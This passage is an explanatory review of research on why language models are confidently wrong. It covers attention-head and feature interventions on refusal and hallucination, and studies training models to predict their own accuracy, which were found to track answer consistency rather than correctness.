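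Training can also change how the late layers set confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state calibrated confidence, then used the logit lens to see what had changed. In the late layers, wrong answers that had led to high confidence scores before training now led to low ones.

*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) intervenes only on attention heads. On a set of science questions, this improved calibration in all the models tested, while temperature scaling gave smaller or less consistent improvements. An older method that also edits heads made calibration worse in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Attention heads can evidently raise or lower confidence. But changing a head's output changes the content it passes on, so none of these interventions shows that the softmax inside the head caused the miscalibration.

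### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Overconfidence can also begin with the decision to answer. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude has a circuit, active by default, that makes it say it can't answer. When the model recognizes a person or thing, a "known entity" feature (a pattern in its internal vectors) switches the circuit off. Anthropic suggested that hallucinations often happen when the circuit is switched off by mistake. For example, a model might recognize a scientist's name without having learned where that scientist was born.

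Gemma 2 2B has similar features. Strengthening one kind made the model refuse questions about well-known people and things, and strengthening the other made it invent details about unknown ones. Researchers found these features in the base model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that tuning reused a mechanism built in pretraining. The features also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, so attention's role in this process is to retrieve facts.

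The interventions show what controls refusal, not what controls confidence in an answer. A model that no longer refuses may still spread its probability over many answers, as DeepSeek-V3's three different guesses at the same person's birthday suggest.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

If a model's internal vectors contained a general signal of whether it was right, training should be able to teach the model to report it. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

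Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a probe on the last layer reached a correlation of 0.73. Part of this increase may come from using a probe instead of asking the models to state their confidence.

The trained predictions followed two different things. One was accuracy. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's answers are over M options:

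$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

H is the entropy of the answer probabilities. If a model puts 97 percent on one wrong option out of four and 1 percent on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy on that question is 0.01.

For Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar medical topics, predicted accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with true accuracy. Predicted accuracy was far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training ones, predictions correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But when models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their predictions followed consistency again. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely predictions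 followed consistency.

Yax and colleagues conclude that the models learned how accurate they are on particular kinds of question, along with a general signal of how consistent their answers are. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This means the consistency signal exists before the output softmax. But training also adjusted the rest of the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether attention or feed-forward layers produce that signal.

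Consistency is a good guide to accuracy only if the model's answer probabilities are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues found that they are often calibrated in base models but often not after post-training. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a positive but weak relationship between how often a model repeats an answer and whether it is right. When at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. A false belief learned from training text can produce answers as consistent as those from a true belief, so a more accurate reading of the model's internal state would not necessarily reveal the error.
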